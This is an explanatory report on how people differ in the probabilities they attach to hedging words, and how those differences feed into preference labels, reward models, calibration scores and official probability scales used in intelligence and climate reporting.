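# How differing human readings of hedging words affect preference data and reward models

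## How a hedged answer becomes a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often express doubt with words such as "probably", "it might be" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguists call these words and phrases hedges. A hedge gives readers only a rough idea of how far to trust a claim, because no rule ties it to a number. This report uses "reading" to mean the probability that one person takes a hedge to express, and two people's readings of "probably" can differ by tens of percentage points. Readings also affect training, because developers pay people, called raters, to compare model answers, then fit a second model to those comparisons and use its scores to train the first. Those scores are affected by what the raters take "probably" to mean and how they feel about seeing it.

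A chatbot could answer the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" in several ways. "It opened in 1869" is a plain statement, with no marker of certainty or doubt. "It probably opened in 1869" contains a hedge, and "I'm certain it opened in 1869" contains a strengthener, a phrase that marks high certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) sorts chatbot answers into these categories and calls hedges "weakeners". Phrases such as "I believe it's 1869", which fall somewhere between certainty and doubt, are called moderate hedges.

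Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and machines express doubt, that speakers also hedge to be polite. Someone who writes "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt about it. There is little need for politeness when giving a canal's opening date, so a hedge there probably expresses doubt. In answers to much of what people ask chatbots, the reason for a hedge is less clear.

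### From two answers to a score

The standard way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of continuing text. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

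In the comparison step, a rater sees the Suez question with both answers underneath and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, some use an even number of points to prevent ties, and some ask for a separate grade for each answer. Training often uses only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

If the rater picks the plain statement, the dataset gains a preference pair consisting of the question, the chosen answer ("It opened in 1869") and the rejected one ("It probably opened in 1869"). The pair doesn't include the rater's reason. The rater may have known the date and thought the hedge needless, or may not have known it, taken "probably" to mean about 60%, and wanted something firmer. A rater who took "probably" to mean 90% and just liked the shorter sentence would have left the same label. As Lambert stresses,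 "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen, not correct. If both answers had given 1859, the rater could still have chosen the plain one, and the pair would have trained the reward model to score a confident mistake above a hedged one.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into one number, the score. To fit it, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, write it in this form:

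P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Suppose a question has two answers, a plain statement A and a hedged statement B, which the reward model scores as r_A and r_B. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model predicts an even split between raters when the gap is 0. It predicts that 73% pick the plain statement when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 27% when it is −1.

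A reward model's prediction of which of two answers a person will prefer depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

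To fit the model, the training program computes −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each preference pair and adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average. This value is small when the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. The method is logistic regression on score differences. If 100 raters compare the two Suez answers and 70 choose the plain statement, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

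That figure assumes that the developers keep all 100 labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers more often take a majority vote first, which reduces the 100 labels to one, "plain statement preferred", and discards the 30 dissenting labels. A wider gap between the two answers' scores then always fits that pair better, and only the rest of the data and the short training run limit the gap.

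Real datasets seldom pair answers that differ by only one word, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* warns, labels grow noisy and expensive when the two answers are too alike. Answers that differ in hedging usually differ in length, detail and correctness too, so the score a reward model gives to "probably" comes from many comparisons in which the word was only part of what the rater was judging.

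Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this step. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Call the weight on this penalty β. The best possible solution then has a simple property:

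new odds of plain over hedged = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

With β at 1 and a gap of 0.85, the odds in favour of the plain statement rise by a factor of 7/3, the same ratio as the raters' votes. With β at 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 4,800. Actual training runs stop short of this ideal solution, but a 70–30 split among raters can still produce a model that hardly ever writes "probably" in answer to that question.

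Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. DPO rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a label against a hedged answer pushes the model in the same direction. RLHF has also become one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers now do much of the training with rewards from automatic checkers, and preference labels can come from other AI models as well as from people. Lambert describes what is left to preference training as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify tastes. The choice between "it opened" and "it probably opened" is at least partly a matter of style or taste.

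### Calibration, and the number behind a hedge

None of these steps checks whether "probably" was the right word. The usual test is calibration, which measures how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true. For example, Ulmer and colleagues say that claims made with confidence 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100.

Expected calibration error puts a figure on the mismatch. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, an introduction to the subject, goes through the calculation. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the share of answers that were correct (the accuracy) and the average stated confidence, and find the difference between them, ignoring its sign. Then average the differences, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

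expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 20 answers. It attaches confidence 0.7 to ten of them and gets seven right, so the difference between confidence and accuracy is 0. It attaches 0.9 to the other ten and gets six right, a difference of 0.3. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

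A classifier can have zero calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Pavlovic gives the example of a classifier that labels ten pictures "cat", each with confidence 0.7, when seven of them are cats. Its calibration error is zero, but it cannot tell which pictures show cats. Roughly the same would be true of a chatbot that was right 70% of the time and put "probably" in front of every answer, provided that "probably" means 0.7.

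The formula subtracts a confidence from an accuracy, so it needs the confidence as a number rather than a word. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) start from this problem, since the standard measures need a score that text does not supply. Researchers therefore convert the hedge to a number first. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common ways to do this: taking values from human ratings of each phrase, learning a conversion from a small calibration set, or asking an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a human rater) to read the phrase in context and supply a number.

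The number assigned to a hedging word can determine whether a model appears calibrated. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 100 answers and 70 of them are right. If "probably" counts as 0.7, the calibration error is 0. If it counts as 0.85, the model looks overconfident, with an error of 0.15, and at 0.55 it looks underconfident by the same amount. If half the readers take the word to mean 0.55 and the other half 0.85, the average reading is 0.7. The error calculated from that average is 0, even though every reader misjudges the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

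*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) concedes that a simple average of readings is a poor choice and suggests giving each hedge a distribution instead. Wang and colleagues do this. For example, they might represent "maybe" by a curve that peaks at 0.5 and falls away on both sides, then spread each "maybe" answer across the bins according to how much of the curve lies in each. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits such curves to a whole list of hedges. A curve preserves the spread of readings, which an average discards, but it doesn't record who holds which reading. It can also mix one person's vague sense of a word with a real difference between two people who each have a definite meaning in mind.

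### Three reasons for a split vote

Of the 100 raters described earlier, 70 chose the plain statement. Reward modelling conventionally treats the other 30 labels as noise, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues set out to challenge. For hedges, the split could have at least three causes.

People may consistently read the hedge in different ways. A rater who always takes "probably" to mean 60% finds the hedged answer weak, while one who takes it to mean 90% finds it nearly as informative as the plain statement, and perhaps more careful. Both would make the same choice again a month later, and neither is mistaken. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" here, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid.

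The same rater may also read the hedge differently on different occasions. They might take "probably" to mean 80% in the morning and 65% after three hours of labelling, or might skim past the word altogether.

Raters may instead agree on what a hedge means but share a dislike of hedged answers. For example, they may all read "probably" as 80% and all find that it makes the answer sound feeble. Their taste then creates a penalty on hedging, meaning that the hedged answer scores lower than the same answer without the hedge.

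In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate the sources of variation in labels in roughly this way. Their model has one term for errors that an item causes in all raters, another for a rater's stable tendencies and another for passing conditions such as fatigue. For tasks where people can reasonably disagree, they add a term for each rater's own interpretation of the item. Consistent differences in how raters read "probably" belong under interpretation, and the effects of tiredness belong under passing conditions. A shared dislike of hedging fits less well. The closest term is the one for errors common to all raters, but Chew and colleagues mean errors caused by ambiguous or difficult items, whereas a dislike of hedging would affect ratings in the same direction wherever a hedge appeared. The dislike is also an error only if the reward is meant to measure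 something else, such as honest confidence, since developers who aim to give people answers they like would want the reward model to learn it.

One round of labelling cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each can produce 70 votes against 30. A second round with the same raters helps. Raters with fixed readings will make the same choice again. If each rater instead picks the plain statement with probability 0.7 independently each time, the two rounds will match for only 58% of raters (0.7² + 0.3²). But a mild shared dislike of hedging that tips an otherwise even choice also gives 58%. To distinguish this dislike from wavering readings, the researcher has to fix the meaning, for example by telling every rater that "probably" means 80%. If raters who accept that definition still penalise the hedged answer, their reading of the word cannot be the cause.

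These problems call for different remedies. More raters per pair would average out the variation within each person, but would not remove stable differences in how people read hedging words, which can change the size of the fitted reward gap and even its sign. If raters share a dislike of hedging, adding more of them would only measure that dislike more precisely. Clearer instructions, such as a stated range for "probably", might bring people's readings closer together, but would do little for a tired rater or one who dislikes the word at any probability. Changing the objective to reward the model when its confidence matches the facts, rather than when raters approve, could remove the dislike from the score. The developers would still have to assign a number to "probably" and decide whose reading to base it on.

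## Surveys of the probability people attach to hedging words

Psychologists and statisticians have studied how people interpret probability words since at least the 1960s. They mostly study phrases about events, such as "rain is likely" or "there's a good chance of recovery". A chatbot's hedges often concern settled facts, as in "I think it opened in 1869", and there is less evidence on how people read those. The surveys are still the best evidence of how much readings differ between people and what besides the word itself affects a reading.

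### How the surveys ask

Researchers most often ask people which single percentage best fits a phrase. For Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, a dataset released in 2026, more than 5,000 visitors to an online quiz gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order.

A single number doesn't show the range of probabilities a person would accept for a word. Someone who answers "70%" for "probable" might accept anything from 55% to 90%. Other surveys therefore ask for the lowest and highest acceptable values. In *An Empirically Grounded Approach to Extend the Linguistic Coverage and Lexical Diversity*, Engelmann and Hahn (2014) asked readers for such ranges, using sentences drawn mainly from biomedical abstracts. The readers moved two sliders to mark the range of probability that the writer of each sentence seemed to have in mind. On average, they placed "might" between 31% and 60%.

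Researchers can also reverse the question by naming a probability and asking which phrases suit it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, tested 18 expressions with all three procedures. For the reversed question, they named probabilities from 5% to 95% in steps of 5. The results agreed closely, so the meanings these surveys report don't depend much on which of these questions researchers ask.

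The layout of a questionnaire affects how much people disagree about hedging words. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment by Hamm in which people disagreed less about 19 phrases when they saw them in order of probability than when they saw them shuffled. An ordered list lets people place each phrase between its neighbours, but a rater who reads a single "probably" in a chatbot's answer has no list to compare it with.

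### One person's sense of a word

A best number and a range don't show how well a phrase fits the other probabilities in that range. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) tre​ats a phrase as a vague category of probabilities and measures how well each probability fits it. The result is a membership function, μ(p), which is 0 if the phrase doesn't fit the probability p at all, 1 if it fits perfectly, and between 0 and 1 if it fits partially.

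Suppose that, for one reader, "probable" doesn't fit 50% or anything lower. The fit improves steadily up to 80%, where it is perfect, and then drops steadily to nothing at 95%, because this reader would call that "almost certain". Halfway up the slope, at 65%, the membership value is 0.5. The peak, 0.8, is one candidate for the reader's best single number. Another is the average of all probabilities weighted by membership:

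W = ∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp

Here W is 0.75, a little below the peak, because the curve slopes more gently on the left. A matching formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.09, which measures how vague the word is for this one reader. The spread of readings between people is separate and depends on how far apart their curves are.

To find the curves, Wallsten and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners, wheels on which a marked area represented a probability. People judged which spinner a phrase described better, and by how much. The curves also predicted well how the same people judged in a different task, where they saw one spinner and chose which of two phrases described it better.

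People's curves differ in shape as well as position. In an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 44% of the curves for "very good chance" rose to a peak and then fell, while another 44% kept rising towards certainty. Readers with a rising curve think "very good chance" is a good way to describe something almost sure to happen, while those with a peaked curve find it odd.

Hedging words also differ in how wide a range of probabilities a single reader thinks they cover. When Wallsten and colleagues asked for a lower and an upper limit, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Membership functions keep this vagueness separate from disagreement between people, unlike the pooled curves that some calibration researchers use. However, Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that they require many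 judgments from every participant for every phrase. Most large surveys ask for only one number per phrase.

### Stable averages and differing readers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiles the average probabilities that respondents in 20 studies gave to 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly across the studies, even though the questions, instructions and contexts differed. Mosteller and Youtz also surveyed science writers in the United States and Canada, and 238 replied, 37% of those asked (*Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions*, 2006).

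Mosteller and Youtz found that modifiers such as "very" roughly halve the distance between a phrase's average probability and the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" averages 73%, which is 27 points short of 100%, "very likely" should average about 86%. The rule holds up well in Kucharski's data, collected more than three decades later. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated averages of 73% for "likely" and 85% for "highly likely" from these data.

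Surveys half a century apart give similar figures. In 1967, Lichtenstein and Newman's respondents put "likely" at 72% on average and "unlikely" at 18%. The averages in Kucharski's quiz were 73% and 19%. A 2018 online survey asked 881 Dutch speakers about 29 phrases common on a Dutch news site, and their averages for the equivalent words were 75% and 16%. In all three surveys, the average for "unlikely" is about nine points further from 50% than the average for "likely". Reagan and colleagues found more generally that positive expressions are closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except in phrases with the word "chance". A researcher who scores "likely" at 0.73 and "unlikely" at 0.27 to measure a model's calibration would therefore score "unlikely" about eight points too high.

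Individual answers vary widely around these averages. Thimons calculated the figures in the table from the answers of 5,174 people who took Kucharski's quiz, except those for "possible", which was not in the quiz. Its row comes from a summary of earlier research by Ulmer and colleagues.

| Phrase | Mean reading (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Middle 80% of readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94 | 5.8 | 90–99 |
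| Likely | 73 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 71 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 57 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| About even | 50 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Might happen | 40 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 19 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Possible | 42 | not given | 17–89 (reported range) |

People agree most about the probability meant by "about even" and by phrases close to certainty, and least about words for possibility, such as "might happen". At least one person in ten put "might happen" at 15% or lower, and at least one in ten put it at 60% or higher. "May happen" and "could happen" have nearly the same averages and spreads, so if a model swaps one of these phrases for another, its readers as a group will interpret it in much the same way.

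People read "possible" less consistently than other hedging words. Mosteller and Youtz found that average readings were stable except for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Some of their respondents took it literally to mean anything that isn't impossible, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Others took it to mean "barely possible" and gave it a low number. An average of 42% combines these two uses, and the average varies from survey to survey. Engelmann and Hahn's readers, who saw the word in sentences from biology, averaged 56%. Readings of the Dutch equivalent were mostly between 20% and 70%, with a peak at 50%.

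Fewer surveys cover expressions of belief, which chatbots use often. One that does is the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, for which Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider collected readings of 17 phrases from 123 people, mostly undergraduates, in 2019. The median reading of "we believe" was 75%, and the middle half of readings ran from 65% to 85%, compared with 65% to 75% for "likely". If people read "I believe" the same way, they disagree more about this moderate hedge than about the standard probability word "likely".

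Some of the measured spread comes from rounding and mistakes rather than from different interpretations of the words. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than half the answers were multiples of 10, and one person in five gave only round numbers. But rounding adds little to the spread. If everyone had rounded to the nearest 10, that alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, and removing it would lower the standard deviation for "likely" only from 10.3 to 9.9. Mistakes can add more. "Highly unlikely" has a standard deviation of 12.4 points in the raw data, larger than that of "likely", although the middle 80% of answers lie between 1% and 20%. Kucharski suspects that some people misread it as "highly likely", and he removes the most extreme answers before his analysis. Raters can make the same mistake when skimming a model's response.

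Surveys can produce stable averages even when people disagree widely, because averaging cancels differences between individuals. The typical error of an average of n readings is the standard deviation divided by √n. For "might happen", two surveys of 50 similar people each would usually produce averages within 3 or 4 points of each other. If readings follow a bell curve, two people picked at random would differ by about 20 points. Mosteller and Youtz compared averages, but a preference dataset with one rater per pair depends on individual readings. A developer can fairly use 40% as the average reading of "might happen", but can't assume that the next rater will read it that way.

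Hiring experts would probably not narrow the differences in interpretation. The Dutch survey included 226 people who worked with statistics at least monthly, and their average for each phrase was within four points of the average for the other 655 respondents. They agreed with each other slightly more than the other respondents did about extreme phrases such as "very likely", but no more about phrases in the middle of the scale. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, likewise found almost identical medians among physicians, medical students and other medical professionals.

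People also underestimate how much others differ from them. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked doctors to give a range for each of 14 phrases that would include 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges included less than 65% of them. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson gave auditors the same task with 23 phrases in 1994, and the auditors' ranges included only 56%. A rater who reads "probably" as 60% and rejects an answer for sounding weak may not realize that a colleague reads it as 85%. People who write instructions for raters could easily make the same mistake and see no need to define the word.

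### The same reader on different occasions

The evidence suggests that much of the difference between people's readings is lasting, so asking each rater several times would not average it away. Bryant and Norman reported in 1980 that individuals interpret probability phrases fairly consistently over time, and Wallsten and colleagues described the differences between their participants' membership functions as "large but stable". People also rank phrases consistently, even when they disagree with others about the numbers.

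Some readers also contradicted themselves in Kucharski's quiz, where each person's first and last of ten comparisons used the same two phrases in reverse order. A changed answer means little if the phrases are near-synonyms, such as "could happen" and "might happen"; respondents as a whole split almost evenly over which of those is more probable.

A 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten, which Wallsten and Budescu review, suggests that individuals can be very inconsistent in how they use hedging words. On several occasions, twenty people chose their own words for the probabilities shown on 11 spinners, and they used 111 different phrases in total. In about half the cases, one person's use of a phrase varied more from occasion to occasion than its use varied between people. But the participants were choosing phrases rather than interpreting them, and a person may have several acceptable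 words for 70% while always understanding "probably" in the same way.

Repeated surveys are also hard to interpret. Wallsten and Budescu note that if someone gives 70% for "probable" in one session and 75% in the next, the change could be an error, or the person may find both numbers acceptable. There is good evidence that people differ consistently in how they read hedging words. Each person's reading also varies somewhat, and the surveys don't show how much each kind of variation contributes to disagreement among raters.

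### What changes a reading when the word does not

People take a hedging word to mean a higher probability when they expect the event it describes to be common. Psychologists call this the base-rate effect. Wallsten and colleagues found it even among weather forecasters, who use "chance" in rain forecasts for official probabilities of 30% to 50%. When told there was a "chance" that an ankle twisted at soccer was sprained rather than broken, which is common, the forecasters took the word to mean 39% on average. They took it to mean 18% when told there was a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare.

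If the effect carries over from events to facts, a rater who already suspects that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 will read "probably 1869" as a stronger claim than a rater who has never heard of the canal would. The two may disagree about the hedge only because they know different things. This would be hard to detect in training data, since the raters most likely to read the hedge as strong would also be the most likely to think the answer correct.

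Differing expectations may also explain why context tends to increase disagreement. Beyth-Marom, working with political forecasters, and Brun and Teigen, working with students, found that people's readings of most phrases differed more in a specific context than without one. Druzdzel had argued the opposite, that readings of a bare phrase vary more because people each invent their own context for it. The Dutch survey tried to avoid both problems by using sentences that could fit almost any situation, such as "It is likely that this plan succeeds", and readings still differed widely. Surveys of isolated words therefore probably understate how much raters' readings differ when a hedge appears in a real answer.

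The seriousness of the outcome matters too, though the evidence is less consistent. Weber and Hilton found that people read phrases about medical conditions as expressing higher probabilities when the consequences were worse. Serious illnesses also tend to be rarer, so severity and base rate are hard to separate in such a study. Ulmer and colleagues report that Bonnefon and Villejoubert addressed this by comparing two equally common conditions, deafness and insomnia. People still read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness. But Sutherland and colleagues found that cancer patients responded similarly to phrases about the side effects of a blood transfusion whether the side effect was illness or death.

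Politeness may explain the higher readings. According to Bonnefon and Villejoubert, a tactful doctor may call a tumour "possibly malignant" when they think it probably is, and save "probably" for cases where they are quite sure. A patient who knows this habit adjusts the probability upwards. Teigen reports that patients often recognise such understatements, but can misunderstand if they take them literally. A rater who assumes a chatbot is being tactful about a bad test result would read its "possibly" as a higher probability than a rater who takes the word literally, and neither can tell from the answer alone whether the chatbot is being tactful.

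Two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu reviewed found that people who received a verbal forecast generally placed it closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. On that evidence, a model that chose its words to match the numbers writers have in mind would still seem less sure than intended, whether it wrote "very likely" or "very unlikely". Grammar can also matter. Løhre and Teigen found that people said "I am 70% certain" and "it is 60% certain" about the same event, which suggests that a certainty a speaker claims personally differs in meaning from one stated as a fact about the world.

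Phrases also have a direction, an idea from Teigen and Brun that Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) took up in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*. A positive phrase such as "it's possible" draws attention to the event happening, while a negative one such as "it's not certain" draws attention to it not happening. Teigen (2022) stresses in *Combining verbal forecasts* that direction is distinct from a phrase's position on the probability scale. "Success is possible" and "success is not certain" can therefore suggest the same 40% probability while the first encourages the reader and the second warns them.

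This makes it harder to separate differing readings from a dislike of hedging. Two raters could agree that "it's possible that this drug helps" and "it's not certain that this drug helps" both mean 40%, have no general objection to hedges, and still prefer the first sentence. Their labels would train a reward model to score one hedge above the other.

### Languages and countries

Companies recruit raters in many countries, and many of them read English as a second language. Studies of translated phrases give only indirect evidence of how these raters read hedging words. Mosteller and Youtz judged the effects of translation to be mild, and the Dutch averages for "likely" and "unlikely" fit that judgment. Davidson and Chrisman (1994), Doupnik and Richter (2003) and Harris and colleagues (2013) found larger differences when they compared English phrases with their French, German and Chinese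 counterparts, respectively. Average readings differed from the English ones in all three languages, and readings also varied much more between people in French and Chinese than in English. A rater who mentally translates "probable" into another language might give it the meaning it has in that language, although these studies did not test whether people do so.

Nationality and age seem to make little difference among people who read the words in English. In Kucharski's data, Americans' estimates for the same phrase were about 1.03 times those of Britons, or about 72% where a Briton would say 70%. Estimates from people aged 55 to 64 were about 0.97 times those from people aged 35 to 44. Both differences are much smaller than those between individuals of the same age and country.

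The quiz is a weaker guide to how non-native readers interpret these words. Its respondents came from 64 countries, but two in three lived in Britain or the United States. Of the 5,174 respondents, 720 described themselves as fluent in English as a second language and only 40 as not fluent. The group of 720 is large enough to detect a large difference between native and fluent second-language readers, but 40 people are far too few to say much about readers with weaker English. The respondents were also highly educated and had chosen to take a quiz about probability words, so they are not typical of readers in any country.

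Engelmann and Hahn's readers are closer to the case of interest, since 65 of the 86 were German speakers judging English sentences. Another 16 were English speakers, and five spoke other languages. Their averages for ordinary hedges look familiar, with "likely" at 68%. But their readings of "unlikely", "cannot" and "no evidence" formed two clusters, one low and one surprisingly high. Thirty-nine people placed all three expressions below 50%, 15 placed all three at 50% or above, and 32 gave a mixture. Engelmann and Hahn dropped the high readings before averaging these three expressions, which is why their average for "unlikely" was 16%.

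Engelmann and Hahn compared the three groups on the other 24 expressions and found a significant difference on only one, "unknown", which the 15 placed at a median of 60% and the consistently low group at 30%. The 15 were therefore not simply careless, and some people were probably rating a different claim. Someone who writes "this protein cannot bind to DNA" thinks that binding is unlikely and that the sentence is probably true, and a reader could rate either one. Native speakers might do the same, but the sample has too few of them to tell. A chatbot's "there's no evidence that this works" is ambiguous in the same way, so two raters could give it opposite numbers even if they understood every word alike.

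## Official definitions of probability words and whether readers follow them

A company that employs raters could try to get them to read hedging words more consistently by defining the words, for example by telling everyone that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have used such definitions for years, and psychologists have tested whether readers follow them.

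### Kent's table

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. The group had agreed on the wording but not its meaning, and had already issued 28 other estimates in the same way.

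Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserves "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible but to which nobody can attach odds. Kent later accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so a reader who took each phrase in "we believe it is likely" to mean 75% could multiply them and get 56%. Kent chose to ignore "we believe" and take the odds from "likely" alone. Someone who reads "I think it's probably 1869" in a chatbot's answer also has to decide whether to combine the two hedges, but has no such rule to follow.

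The table never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that the poets had one strong argument, that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and according to an introductory note to the essay, his efforts "did not prevail".

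### The scales now in use

US intelligence analysts now have an official scale for probability words, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scale has seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). A second set of terms covers the same ranges, and in that set "probably" means 55–80%. ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets and requires yearly training on the standards. It also forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence, because the confidence level describes how good the basis for the judgment is.

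The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own seven-step scale. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces a NATO scale, and *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) gives the one Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. The table compares the terms the scales roughly share.

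| Term | Directive 203 | Climate panel | NATO | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% | below 10% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | below 33% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
| About even | 45–55% | 33–66% | 40–60% | no term |
| Likely | 55–80% | above 66% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 80–95% | above 90% | above 90% | 75–85% |

A probability of 88% is "very likely" under Directive 203 but only "likely" under the climate panel's and NATO's scales. The British scale has no term for it. The climate panel's ranges also overlap, since "likely" covers everything above 66%, including the "very likely" range.

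Ho and colleagues point out that small committees of experts usually write official probability scales without studying how readers use the words. Some of the ranges fit ordinary usage poorly. In the surveys, the average reading of "unlikely" was 16% to 19%, which falls in Directive 203's range for "very unlikely". The average for "highly likely" was 85%, below the climate panel's range for "very likely".

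Analysts may not follow the scale closely either. In The Cipher Brief, an intelligence practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely", but without the percentages.

### Four ways to show readers the definition

In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the directive's scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants all read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' authors had in mind.

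The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the table of definitions, and a third could hover over a phrase to see its numerical range. The fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

To measure agreement, Wintle and colleagues compared each reader's range with the official one:

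overlap = (lower of the two upper limits − higher of the two lower limits) / (higher of the two upper limits − lower of the two lower limits)

If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the guideline gives 5–20%, the two ranges share 15 − 5 = 10 points and together cover 20 − 1 = 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The overlap is negative when the ranges don't touch.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
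|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover feature helped little, partly because fewer than half of people used them. In the group with the link, 47% opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. In the hover group, 46% reported using the feature, for four or five sentences on average. Among people who used the aids at least once, the overlap rose only to 44% for the table and 49% for the hover feature.

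Mandel and Irwin criticise the overlap formula because it penalises precision. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–70% agrees fully with the official 55–80% but scores 10/25, or 40%. They prefer to measure the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. When they reanalysed the data this way, agreement rose in every group, but the differences between the formats remained.

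The gain from the brackets is harder to interpret, because anyone who copied the printed range would score 100%, however they would otherwise have understood the word. The experiment therefore shows that readers take account of a number in front of them, but it gives little evidence about whether they learned a new meaning for the word. Even with the range in view, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

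### Why "unlikely" did worse

The overlap was lowest for "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely". Best estimates also varied more for these two phrases, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The directive's ranges are equally wide for the negative and positive phrases, so range width can't explain the lower overlap.

Wintle and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that negative phrases only suggest that the event won't happen, which may leave readers less sure what number to give. The other is that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice judging how often "unlikely" things happen. Some readers may also have rated the opposite claim, as probably happened in Engelmann and Hahn's survey, and even a few would widen the spread considerably.

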